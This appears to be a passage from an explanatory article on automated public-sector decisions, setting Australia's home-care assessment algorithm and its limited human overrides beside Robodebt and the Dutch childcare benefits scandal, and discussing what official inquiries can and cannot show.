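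The 132 changes do not show what went wrong. A reviewer may have found a fault in the rules, or may have corrected an answer and run the algorithm again. The department should publish the reasons for each change, because they would help to settle whether the errors came from the rules or the assessors.

Appeals can still be useful in a rules-based system. If one successful appeal reveals a faulty rule, the agency can apply the corrected rule to all stored answers and find everyone else affected, including people who never complained. Anderson criticised the department for making too little use of complaints to detect such problems.

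### Attempts to restore human judgement

The opposition's aged care spokeswoman, Senator Anne Ruston, introduced a bill to restore assessors' discretion. It would require notices to explain how the tool was used and allow anyone assessed since November 2025 to ask for a reassessment, according to HelloCare (2026). The bill passed the Senate, but the governing Labor party then moved to shut down debate on it, Aged Care Insite reports.

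In November 2026, a Senate committee also called for a change in the law, in an interim report with 19 recommendations. It wants people to be able to intervene at the point of assessment, so that applicants do not have to appeal afterwards. Labor's senators reserved their comments for the final report, which the committee has postponed until November 2027.

The government prefers to keep exceptions narrow and expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. That route could help someone with a rare condition the rules did not anticipate, but it would do little about a rule that puts thousands of people one level too low, because their cases would not be exceptional. Anderson also doubted that a procedure announced in July, which lets assessors refer wrong decisions to the department, would be enough.

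The government has also commissioned an independent review of how the algorithms set funding and priority, and plans to publish it in the first half of 2027. By then the new route will have been open for six months at most. The reviewers could learn more from the overrides assessors made before November 2025, if the department kept records of them. Clinicians could assess a sample of those cases without seeing either result, and the reviewers could use their assessments to judge whether the assessor or the algorithm had chosen the better level.

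### Robodebt

In February 2026, Ryan asked Rae in Parliament whether the home-care reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). She was referring to Robodebt, the scheme that between 2015 and 2019 used tax office income data to look for people who had been overpaid benefits.

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax data often covered a whole year. The scheme divided the annual income evenly across 26 fortnights, a method known as income averaging. For example, a woman might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and received benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The computer would have spread her A$26,000 across the year as A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she had no work, and could then have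 calculated a debt even though she owed nothing.

Before Robodebt, officials investigated mismatches in reported income themselves and could ask employers for records. Robodebt left people to disprove the debt themselves. They might have to find payslips from a job they had left years earlier, and if they could not, the department could charge them based on their average income.

Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly assumed that averaging a person's annual income could prove what they had earned in a particular fortnight. An official who rechecked the calculation would have confirmed the debt, because the arithmetic was right. In a court case in November 2019, the government conceded that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. By then it had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

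Appeals had uncovered the problem more than two years earlier. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not challenge his rulings in a higher forum, but it kept using averaging. Decisions at that level of the tribunal were not public, so other people with the same kind of debt could not easily learn about them. The appeals therefore helped the people who made them but did not correct the scheme.

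The Robodebt royal commission reported in July 2023. According to a passage quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the commission considered the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. That seems right if the human would have asked a recipient for the date she lost her job, but a person who only approved the computer's calculation would have made little difference.

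Two of the royal commission's recommendations apply directly to home care, and Anderson found that the health department had complied with neither. The first was to provide a way to seek a review, give explanations in plain language, and publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The second was to set up a body to monitor and audit such decisions. A single department could hardly create a government-wide auditor by itself, so the whole government shares responsibility for the failure to create one.

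The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that computers had also cancelled job seekers' payments between April 2022 and July 2024 without the human oversight the law required. The law had changed, but the agencies had not updated their systems. The last of these cancellations came about a year after the royal commission's report.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud. Officials manually checked the riskiest applications, so the computer did not decide alone, but they could not see why an application had a high score. Parents under investigation could not find out either, so they had trouble knowing what to disprove.

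If parents made a small mistake, such as leaving out a document or failing to pay a minor part of the childcare costs, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials believed the law gave them no choice. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, supported this strict reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Parents who appealed before then could lose even if the judge thought the outcome was harsh.

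Officials also had reasons not to use the discretion they did have. Politicians had demanded tougher action after an earlier benefits fraud, and the government expected anti-fraud work to pay for itself through the money it recovered. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on the memo. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a Dutch parliamentary committee blamed the civil service, ministers, Parliament and the courts.

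The model was only part of this scandal. Many families came under suspicion because investigators had targeted their childcare agency, and the harsh repayment rules applied no matter how a case was selected. Without the model, some families would have avoided an investigation, but the repayments would have been no fairer.

| | Australian home care | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
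| What the computer produced | A funding level and a priority | A debt | A risk score |
| What officials could change | The answers, but not the result | The debt, if the person supplied pay records | The outcome of the investigation, within strict repayment rules |
| What went wrong | Nobody could correct a bad result at the assessment | The method had no lawful basis | Reviewers lacked information and were under pressure to recover money |

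In Australian home care, an override could help if qualified assessors notice results that do not fit the person they are assessing. In Robodebt, officials would have had to refuse to apply the method at all, and the lawyers and senior managers who had reason to doubt its legality were best placed to stop it. The Dutch officials needed to know why the model had flagged a family, and they needed permission to treat a small mistake as minor.

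### Who bore the consequences

In both older cases, the people who had received benefits suffered first and most. Dutch families lost homes and savings. In Australia, the royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker and formed another government after the next election. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality data, and taxpayers in effect paid the fine.

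The politicians responsible for Robodebt had lost power in an election by the time the royal commission reported. In 2024 Australia's public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. Only four still worked for the public service. Their penalties included fines and demotions, which could not be imposed on those who had left, including two former department heads. The government refunded the money it had collected and agreed to pay compensation.

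In home care, the people harmed so far have been those who received too little or waited too long. The health minister, Mark Butler, and Rae responded to Anderson's report by saying they had listened and acted. The Aged Care Act includes a statement of older people's rights, but the Inspector-General points out that the statement places obligations only on care providers. The government has a separate duty to design a system that respects those rights, but the Act specifies no consequences if it fails. The department has also blamed wrong results on the assessors, who have the least power to correct them.

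### What inquiries cannot show

Inquiries are good at establishing how a failure happened. They can show that a manager received legal advice and ignored it, which no experiment or accuracy test could reveal. But governments rarely open an inquiry into a system that works, so inquiries provide little evidence about how common such failures are.

Official inquiries can also make an ordinary feature look like a cause. Suppose eight of ten failed systems had no human override. If 80% of successful systems had none either, systems without an override would be no more likely to fail than systems with one. Many routine tax and pension calculations don't need an official's approval, and nobody investigates the correct ones.

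Hindsight also affects inquiries. It makes Palmen's memo and Carney's rulings look like obvious warnings, although large agencies receive many internal objections and lose many individual appeals. To find out how easily managers could have recognised the correct warnings, an inquiry would have to examine the ones that turned out to be wrong. This does not excuse the managers in these cases, who had been told about a specific legal problem and could have asked for a definite answer.

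Inquiries also do not test the remedies they propose. Anderson argues well for letting assessors replace bad results, but he did not measure how many errors they would correct or how many correct results they would make wrong. The independent review could start by having qualified clinicians, who have not seen the algorithm's results, assess a random sample of 1,000 people, including those who never complained. If the clinicians disagreed with the algorithm in 10% of cases, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way. Having two clinicians assess each person separately would show how much of that disagreement was ordinary disagreement between experts.
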